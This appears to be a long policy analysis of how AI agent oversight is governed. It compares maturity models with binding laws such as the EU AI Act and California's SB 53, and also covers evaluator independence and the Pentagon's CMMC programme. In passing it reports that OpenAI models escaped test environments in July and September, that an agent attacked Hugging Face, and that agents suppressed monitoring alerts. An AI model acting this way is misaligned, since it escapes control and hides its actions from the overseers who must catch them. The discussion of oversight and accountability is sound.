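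The right to publish has been harder to settle. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence, but as late as 5 October they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One measure under discussion was having company staff watch the evaluators at work.

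Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If evaluators hear only approved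 answers, they lose much of the benefit of being inside the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

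The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end its arrangement with an evaluator after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection about independence is serious too, though METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic just before the company's planned stock market launch. METR can evidently provide useful information even if it has no power to stop anything.

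Even evaluators with complete freedom would face a scientific problem. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere, and that the uncertainty grows when evaluators test groups of agents rather than one model. Embedded evaluators could partly avoid this problem by examining real work. They could randomly sample last month's agent activity, look for unauthorised actions, and count how many the company's own monitoring had caught.

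## How do maturity models differ from binding requirements?

A maturity model describes how practice improves and usually leaves each organisation to decide how far to go. A binding requirement attaches consequences to failing a stated condition, which gives someone outside the organisation the power to make it act. METR, by contrast, can publish an awkward finding about Anthropic but can't make the company act on it. As of December 2026, few binding requirements deal directly with how people oversee AI agents. The EU's most detailed rules won't apply for another year, and California's law covers only developers of very large models. Voluntary practice can still gain legal force if a legislature, a customer or a court adopts it.

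| | Maturity model | Binding requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | A path from weaker to stronger practice | A floor |
| How results combine | Strengths may offset weaknesses, depending on the scoring rule | Meeting one condition doesn't excuse failing another |
| Who sets the target | Usually the organisation itself | A legislature, a regulator or the other party to a contract |
| Who verifies | The organisation, or an assessor it hires | An authority, an auditor or a court |
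| What failure costs | A lower rating and perhaps some embarrassment | A fine, damages, a court order or a lost contract |
| How fast the text can change | As fast as its owner can publish a new version | Usually as fast as a legislature or agency can act |

Maturity models and binding requirements differ least on verification, because a law can bind a company and still rely on what the company says about its own compliance. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under the state's law, SB 53, and none is an outside audit. Some maturity assessments involve more checking. Under the Australian guide to the Essential Eight, for instance, assessors are supposed to test a control instead of reading the policy about it.

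The speed of revision also varies more than the table suggests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months, while SB 53 requires a review of its definitions only once a year. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department must complete the first review by 1 January 2027 and recommend any updates, which lawmakers can adopt or ignore. But legislators can move quickly when they want to relax a rule. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

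### A level 3 firm that breaks the law

The insurer from the earlier examples averaged 3.0 across its six domains, so it was a level 3 organisation under the most lenient scoring rule. Suppose it has also built an agent that sets health insurance prices, a use that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. By December 2027, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it while it runs and, where appropriate, halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

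The insurer earned a 4 for incident response because it times its drills, but it has no way to halt the pricing agent without taking down the whole sales system. It has reached its target on the maturity scale and can decide next year whether to do better, but it is already in breach of the Act. The maximum fine for this kind of breach is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so an insurer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million. The authority has to consider the firm's organisational measures when it sets the amount, so good logs and practised staff might reduce the fine, though they don't remedy the breach.

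A small firm could be in the opposite position. If it has one agent, a working off switch and hardly any written procedures, it might satisfy the duty to let people stop the system while still being at level 1. It would probably fail a different duty, since the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system. That requirement makes compulsory much of what appears around the middle levels of a maturity model.

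The Act says oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so two lawyers could disagree about whether taking five minutes to stop an agent satisfies the stopping duty. A regulator still has to answer yes or no, and can't give a score of 3 out of 5 as an assessor using a maturity model could.

A firm that follows a maturity model level by level could break the law. OWASP's model puts kill switches at the highest of its four governance levels, so a firm could meet the first three levels and still lack a kill switch that the law requires. The insurer can avoid this by removing legal duties from the scoring and making each one a pass/fail requirement.

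But the insurer shouldn't assume the law covers its biggest risks. Paying household claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the claims agents that could send 80,000 euros to the wrong person probably fall outside these duties. The insurer has to fix that weakness even if the Act doesn't require it.

### What applies to agents today

| Instrument | Who it covers | Force in December 2026 | Consequence of failure |
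|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary, with certification available | The certifier can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Organisations that develop or use high-risk systems | Law, but most duties begin in December 2027 | Fines |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Voluntary, but tied to legal duties | Attention from the regulator |
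| SB 53 (California) | Developers of very large models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of very large models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary, published on 22 January 2026 | None of its own |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | None in law |

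Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, call Singapore's framework the only formal one specifically about AI agents and say that neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent. The framework describes agentic AI as systems that can plan over multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, but acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. That uncertainty would be a bigger problem for a law than for a guide, because a company facing a fine will argue that its product isn't an agent. General laws avoid this problem. For example, Raji and Bashir point out that privacy laws already apply to agents that handle personal data, and some of those laws carry criminal penalties.

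ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that several of the agent maturity models build on, is closest to a maturity model in content. It requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, audit itself, correct the problems it finds and continually improve its management system. An auditor can therefore fail a firm for neglecting continuous improvement. But the standard doesn't set a pace for improvement or specify how quickly someone must be able to stop an agent. A certified retailer could improve its training records every year without changing its refund limits.

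The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it affects how the AI Act is enforced. Developers can follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the code binds neither companies nor courts. However, the European Commission, which enforces those duties, has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will give them "increased trust". A signatory that ignores the code therefore risks an investigation. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

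SB 53 is the strictest of these instruments already in force, though it applies to only a few companies. It covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025). These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must also explain how they use national and international standards, which gives standards like ISO/IEC 42001 a role in a binding law without making them compulsory.

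SB 53 comes closest to agent oversight in its rules on developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but lawmakers made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn about a badly supervised internal agent well before the public does, and the public may never find out.

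The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A wrongly paid refund falls far below that threshold. Even the July attack on Hugging Face might not count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and the loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury.

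New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. Anthropic wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that New York law already required safety frameworks and reports on models' capabilities and risks. The state had passed the law by then, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York measures as a transparency bill that Anthropic backed.

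The White House accord has the most prominent signatories but the least legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, September 2026) describes provisions on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These would be useful at a company that lacked them. But no law backs the accord, so a signatory that dropped its auditor would face criticism but no fine.

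None of the American measures applies to the retailer with the refund agents. The retailer still has to comply with consumer law and its own contracts, so the Air Canada case is a better guide to its legal position than SB 53.

### How voluntary practice hardens

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework legally binding. According to the legislative analysis, a developer that fails to comply with its framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. The state only has to show that the company departed from what it wrote, so it doesn't have to decide what good oversight looks like.

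On 20 September, for example, OpenAI overran its 30-minute limit for pausing after a serious alert by about two hours. If OpenAI had put that limit in its SB 53 framework, the overrun might have been a violation, but a prosecutor would have found a violation much harder to prove if the framework had promised only "timely intervention".

The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A single penalty can be at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. Legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case for these failures, so an outsider harmed by a broken promise cannot sue under this part of the law.

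Contracts can make a practice binding with much less formal process. A hospital might require the supplier of its scheduling agent to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and reserve the right to end the contract if the certificate lapses. The standard would then be binding on that supplier while remaining voluntary for everyone else. The US defence department has done something similar with cybersecurity levels for its contractors.

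Courts can even apply a standard that no company has agreed to. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonably careful firm would have done, and a widely used maturity model could help it decide. If most insurers of similar size required a person to approve large payments, an insurer that didn't would have to explain why.

Following industry custom doesn't always protect a firm from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Although few tug operators supplied radios at the time, the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and available. It said that a whole industry could lag behind what care required. An off switch for agents is also cheap and available, so a court might have little sympathy for a firm that postponed one because its maturity model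 listed the switch only at the top level.

California's case against OpenAI will test how far older laws apply to AI agents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November over the July attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. It could bring both claims without a statute about AI agents.

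Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring and secure test environments, and seeks $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted the 80 incidents that the state alleges, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. A court order could matter more than the money. OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring voluntarily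 in August and can change it at any time, but it would need the court's permission to weaken safeguards that a judge had ordered.

### Do enforceable promises discourage ambitious ones?

Binding requirements probably encourage easier goals, at least when a company can choose which of its promises become enforceable. Suppose a developer is considering ten safety goals, each with a 60% chance of success. It should expect to miss four. If the penalty for each miss is $1 million, the expected cost is $4 million, plus four public findings that it broke the law. Ten easier goals, each with a 95% chance of success, would reduce the expected cost to $500,000. A careful lawyer would recommend the easier goals, although the ambitious ones would lead to more progress if the developer tried equally hard at both.

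Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this prediction. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if necessary. Nathan Calvin, quoted in an earlier thezvi post, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Agents deployed internally now do a large share of Anthropic's work. Amodei has defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

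Arguably, this is the law working as intended, since it sets a minimum and leaves the company free to promise more elsewhere. But the state can enforce only the less demanding document, and readers may mistake the more demanding one for a legal commitment. It's also hard to tell from one company how much the law changed. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part.

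A promise left out of the legal document can still expose a company to legal risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, and he cites as evidence problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, including agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies might respond by publishing fewer promises and reporting fewer failures. Fewer failure reports would be worse, since outsiders rely on them to judge oversight at all.

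SB 53 partly allows for this by exempting false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A goal published with an honest estimate of its chances should be fairly safe under that rule, because it is hard to accuse a company of deception over a target it called uncertain from the start. Anthropic's practice of stating its confidence in each roadmap goal therefore helps the company legally as well as informing readers.

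Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more generally for leaving companies room to revise their commitments. Nuclear power and other mature industries can carry out rigorous risk assessments, but he thinks AI could need decades of research to reach that point. In the meantime, he treats voluntary commitments as early versions of a product, which companies should release, try out and correct. He suggests that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves its open questions. He also thinks policymakers should encourage that revision instead of fixing detailed rules too soon.

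This argument is persuasive for practices nobody yet understands, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects its motives. It's less persuasive for well-understood ones, such as an off switch. It also assumes that revising commitments improves them, and Karnofsky later led the revision that removed Anthropic's general promise to pause. A law could require the well-understood practices outright and, for the rest, require companies to publish goals and report the results truthfully. It could penalize false reports, perhaps heavily, but not missed targets, so companies would risk little by setting ambitious goals.

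### Requirements that rise with capability

A fixed minimum requirement will be too low for future models or too high for today's. Developers have long tried to solve this with internal rules that become stricter as models improve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. This resembles OWASP's grid, which matches the strength of oversight to the kind of agent. But OpenAI can rewrite its framework, and it said in August 2026 that it would. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed rules of this kind that would also apply to their competitors.

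Anthropic's framework from June 2026 keeps the duty in California's SB 53 to follow a published safety framework and adds an annual certificate of compliance, a risk report every six months and a review by an independent evaluator. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and a capability test might eventually supplement the computing threshold.

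The framework would give evaluators more freedom than Anthropic has granted some of them. The company proposed that the law should generally not restrict what evaluators publish, except to protect confidential information. By October, however, it was reserving the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Anthropic also proposed that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

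Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a dangerous model. It listed options, including fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Lawmakers could limit the agency's power by requiring it to go to court first, or by letting it act only on specific violations. They could also start with weaker powers and strengthen them as models improve, postponing the hardest decision.

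Amodei's five principles, published on 30 November, are firmer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them as follows:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
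- **Testing and audits:** a government agency or licensed third party would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would have to give outsiders access close to that of an employee.
- **A waiting period:** a much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
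- **Pacing:** an agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles matter most for agent oversight because they apply before a product is released. OpenAI's July and September escapes both happened at that stage, so a law covering only released products would not have applied to them.

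The waiting period is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out, and it could slow a developer considerably. If a company produced a much better model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave each model 60 days to help build the next one, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. The rule also depends on someone judging which models are "much more capable", and companies would have a reason to understate their improvements.

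thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they have enough force behind them. He worries that a company could satisfy almost any rule about risk reports on paper if it ignored the spirit of the exercise, and the separate compliance framework at Anthropic makes that worry harder to dismiss. Amodei himself presents his company's current steps as experiments instead of permanent commitments.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could be loosened as safety techniques improve. Progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". In September, OpenAI had asked for common technical standards but stressed that these would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to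 NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. OpenAI asked for more in November, but didn't name a regulator or a penalty.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each piece of text in a test set, researchers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's results a week earlier, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports them:

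| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if OpenAI used natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

GPT-4 was therefore about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely continuations. Perplexity is appealing as a measure because it changes smoothly and doesn't run out of hard questions, as ordinary tests do. But Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data, that perplexity doesn't translate directly into abilities, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. That last weakness is serious for an agent, because its perplexity would also stay the same if a company gave it access to the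 payment system.

OpenAI measured these values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A legal limit would need a common test set, held and kept secret by someone other than the developers. A model trained on the test set would predict it better without being more capable in general, and could reach the limit by accident. If developers chose the test data themselves, they could pick less predictable data to make a model appear to be below the limit.

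do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Amodei didn't propose values for his thresholds either. Until someone does, a developer can endorse both plans without knowing whether its next model would be allowed.

Legislation may take some time, and in September Amodei argued that companies should set standards in parallel because AI moves faster than law, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Trump has opposed broad restrictions, but the Democrats' victories in the November midterms could bring closer scrutiny from Congress. Meanwhile, California published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards, emergency powers and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom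 Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

A federal law could strengthen or override these state rules. Amodei says it should set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability for failing to take reasonable care. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

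## What happens when a maturity model becomes compulsory?

The US Department of Defense made a maturity model a condition of its contracts, and in the process removed most of what made it a maturity model. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) started in 2020 as a five-level scale that rated both a company's security controls and how well it managed them. By the time contracts began to require it in November 2025, it had three levels and worked much like a pass-or-fail test. Outside assessments were due to become a normal condition of contracts on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that step in July, mainly because of the cost to small firms.

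### Contractors vouching for themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Many hold unclassified information that would still help an enemy, such as technical drawings. Officials call this controlled unclassified information. Since 2016, the department has required companies that hold it to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the standards agency behind the AI Risk Management Framework.

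At first, companies in effect vouched for their own compliance by signing the contract. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, with basic lapses including weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. In its defence act for 2020, Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

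### Five levels, then three

The 2020 design resembled the software scale of 1987. Each level added security practices and, from level 2, a requirement about how the company managed them:

| Level in 2020 | Practices, counting lower levels | What the company had to show about its process |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Performed | 17 | Nothing beyond carrying out the practices |
| 2: Documented | 72 | Written policies and procedures |
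| 3: Managed | 130 | A plan, with the resources to carry it out |
| 4: Reviewed | 156 | Reviews of whether the practices work |
| 5: Optimizing | 171 | One standard approach across the company, which it keeps improving |

A company with controlled unclassified information needed level 3, which combined NIST's 110 requirements with 20 others. It had to meet all 130 before winning a contract, with no extra time to close gaps. Contractors objected to the complexity, the number of requirements and the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, were especially worried.

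In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version, which dropped the 20 extra practices and all the process requirements:

| Level since 2021 | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
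| 3 | The most critical of that information | The same 110, plus 24 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

A higher level now means that a company handles more sensitive information. The department chooses the level each contract requires, so companies have little reason to seek a higher one, and they get no credit for meeting the requirements unusually well.

The old process requirements tested whether a company was likely to keep up its practices when it was busy or a key employee left. This test resembles Humphrey's question about what an organisation does in a crisis, and the 2021 version mostly dropped it. The practical loss was probably modest, because a company can write a policy for each domain shortly before an assessor arrives, and under the 110 requirements it must still check its controls periodically and monitor them. The bigger loss was the requirement at levels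 4 and 5 for evidence that the practices worked, though the department had expected very few companies to need those levels.

The department finalised the programme's rule in October 2024. A second rule, which put the requirements into contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025 and began a four-phase rollout. Contracts would require self-assessments in the first year, Level 2 assessments by outside assessors from November 2026 and Level 3 assessments from 2027. Full implementation would follow in 2028.

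### How a company passes Level 2

Under the 2024 rule, an assessor starts a company at 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The possible deductions add up to 313, so scores can fall as low as −203. A company that meets everything gets final status. One with gaps can get conditional status, and with it a contract, if it passes three tests:

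- Its score is at least 88, which is 80% of 110.
- Every unmet requirement is worth one point. The exception is encryption that the company uses but that lacks formal government validation, which costs three points.
- None of the gaps is on a short list of things that can't wait. The list includes a written security plan, control over connections to outside systems, and a log of who enters the premises.

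The company then has 180 days to close the gaps and pass a second check, or its conditional status expires. Four imaginary contractors show how the tests interact:

| Contractor | Unmet requirements | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unvalidated encryption (−3) and ten one-point gaps that may wait (−10) | 97 | Conditional pass |
| B | No multi-factor authentication (−5) | 105 | Fail |
| C | 23 one-point gaps that may wait (−23) | 87 | Fail |
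| D | No log of who enters the premises (−1) | 109 | Fail |

Contractor B scores eight points more than A but still fails, because a stolen password could give an intruder access to everything. Under the insurer's average, no single weakness meant automatic failure. If A gets its conditional status on 1 March, it has until 28 August to fix all eleven gaps.

D's result is less harsh than it looks for a single point, because a visitor log is among the basics that even a Level 1 company must have, and Level 1 allows no deferrals. D could also start keeping the log during the assessment, since the rule lets companies present new evidence for up to ten business days after the active assessment.

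### What an outside assessor adds

The same scoring applies when a company assesses itself, and a senior official must then affirm the result every year. If the company knowingly or recklessly overstates its compliance to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees can also sue over the fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

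This threat is real but slow to take effect. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations covering 2018 to 2024. The government alleged that they had stored defence information with a cloud provider that didn't meet the required standard, had lacked security plans for much of that time, and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It didn't allege that anyone had broken in. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but the amount gives other contractors a reason to score themselves honestly.

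An outside assessor could have raised at least one of these problems years earlier, because a Level 2 assessment can't go ahead without a security plan. Outside assessors also find honest mistakes, which the False Claims Act doesn't punish. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argues that self-assessment has already failed among defence contractors. It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but the inspector general's findings support its argument.

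Outside assessors are not fully independent either, because the company chooses and pays them. The rule limits this conflict by barring people from assessing a company they helped prepare in the previous three years. The department suspended routine outside assessments before anyone could learn whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, halted the November phase and all later ones. Officials may currently require only self-assessments, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains, but the 110 requirements remain in force. The department still carries out some assessments itself. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

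A task force had 60 days to review the programme. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and that over half supported the pause. Companies chose whether to respond, so this doesn't establish what most contractors think. By late October the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

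### What small firms paid for

The department blamed the programme's cost for driving innovative companies out of defence work, citing the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms. The agency estimates that cost at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

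The difference is about $205,000, or 35% of the larger figure. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Much of that remaining cost presumably comes from meeting and documenting requirements that have been in contracts since 2016. The department's estimates for an assessment alone ran from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Some firms may therefore have been facing the cost of requirements they had already agreed to meet, because someone would be checking their compliance for the first time.

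The burden can still be unfair to small companies. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told Congress that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any repairs. That is almost $40,000 per employee. A company of 500 would pay much more in total, but probably far less per employee, because writing its security plan wouldn't take a hundred times as long.

Poor labelling adds to the cost. If the department marks a whole package of drawings as controlled when only one of them is sensitive, every firm that touches the package has to secure its systems. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, said she couldn't cut the sensitive parts out of a drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment supplier, because the supplier needs them to do the work. Lattie said the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do more than anything else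 to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Clearer marking would protect the important information just as well, so it is a better remedy than dropping the checks.

### Too few assessors

By December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms. Another 14 had passed the department's inspection and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the inspection. According to projections in the 2024 rule, about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment every three years. Spread evenly, that is about 25,500 assessments a year, or about 278 for each of the 92 firms, more than one every working day.

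Lead assessors were just as scarce. Only 290 people were qualified, so each would have had to lead about 88 assessments a year, starting one roughly every three working days. Demand would have grown over several years, which left time to train more people. But GAO found that the department had not assessed the risk of a shortage or documented a plan for one, partly because officials considered it outside their control.

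Officials said they could waive the assessments where necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't solve the underlying problem and that too many could undermine the programme. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, says the shortage of assessment firms was already raising prices. The Coalition wanted the pause, so its claim alone is weak evidence, but the figures support it. Nobody knows how long the queues would have been, because the suspension came first.

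### An earlier rating in defence contracts

The department had used maturity levels to choose contractors before. In 1999 one of its senior officials, Jacques Gansler, made level 3 of the Capability Maturity Model, or an equivalent, the goal for companies writing software for the largest weapons programmes. A company below level 3 could win the work if it produced a plan and schedule for fixing its weaknesses, much as a contractor with conditional status can today.

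The older rating described an organisation but was usually based on a few of its projects, so a company could earn level 3 with its best teams and then assign the contract work to a different team. The Software Engineering Institute warned defence buyers about this in a 2007 guidebook. CMMC handles the problem better because an assessor examines the systems that will hold the information.

Buyers learned more from the older rating about whether a company had made good practice routine, and it had two further levels for ambitious companies to aim for. Both schemes encourage the level-chasing that Bach complained about, but a CMMC assessor can at least test specific controls, such as whether a login requires a second proof of identity.

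### Would this work for AI agents?

The scoring method would transfer well to AI agents. A hospital that buys scheduling agents could accept a supplier with a few minor gaps, give it a deadline to fix them, and refuse any supplier that can't stop its agents. The labelling problem would transfer too. If a rule covered all AI agents, the insurer would have to treat its 30 letter-drafting agents like the ten that pay claims. A small firm needs a definition of "consequential action" that it can apply without a lawyer.

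Three-year certificates would suit agents badly because an agent's owner may replace its model several times a year. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, already wants CMMC to rely less on assessments of a single moment. Certificates could lapse whenever the model changes, as AgentStripes results do with each new release, but this would require far more assessors. If 10,000 firms each changed models four times a year, they would need 40,000 assessments annually, against about 3,300 with three-year certificates. It would be cheaper to have people assess the controls that don't depend on the model, such as a payment cap or an off switch, and to run automated tests after each model change.

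The requirements can also become outdated. NIST revised its list of requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version. Even after the department changes the rules, updating the training and exams could take up to a year. A list of agent safeguards might similarly be out of date before the first assessors qualify.

Other parts of CMMC depend on having one very large buyer. The department can refuse a contract to any company that fails, and it can make its main contractors impose the same requirements on their own suppliers. The False Claims Act also works only because the government is paying, so a shopper can't use it against a retailer that misleads them about its refund agents.

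Nobody buys such a large share of the services that AI agents provide. The closest equivalent could be a private gatekeeper, like the card networks that impose security standards on merchants that take card payments. A payment network or a big cloud provider could require an off switch and a spending cap from every firm whose agents use its services, although it might hesitate for fear of losing customers to a less demanding rival.

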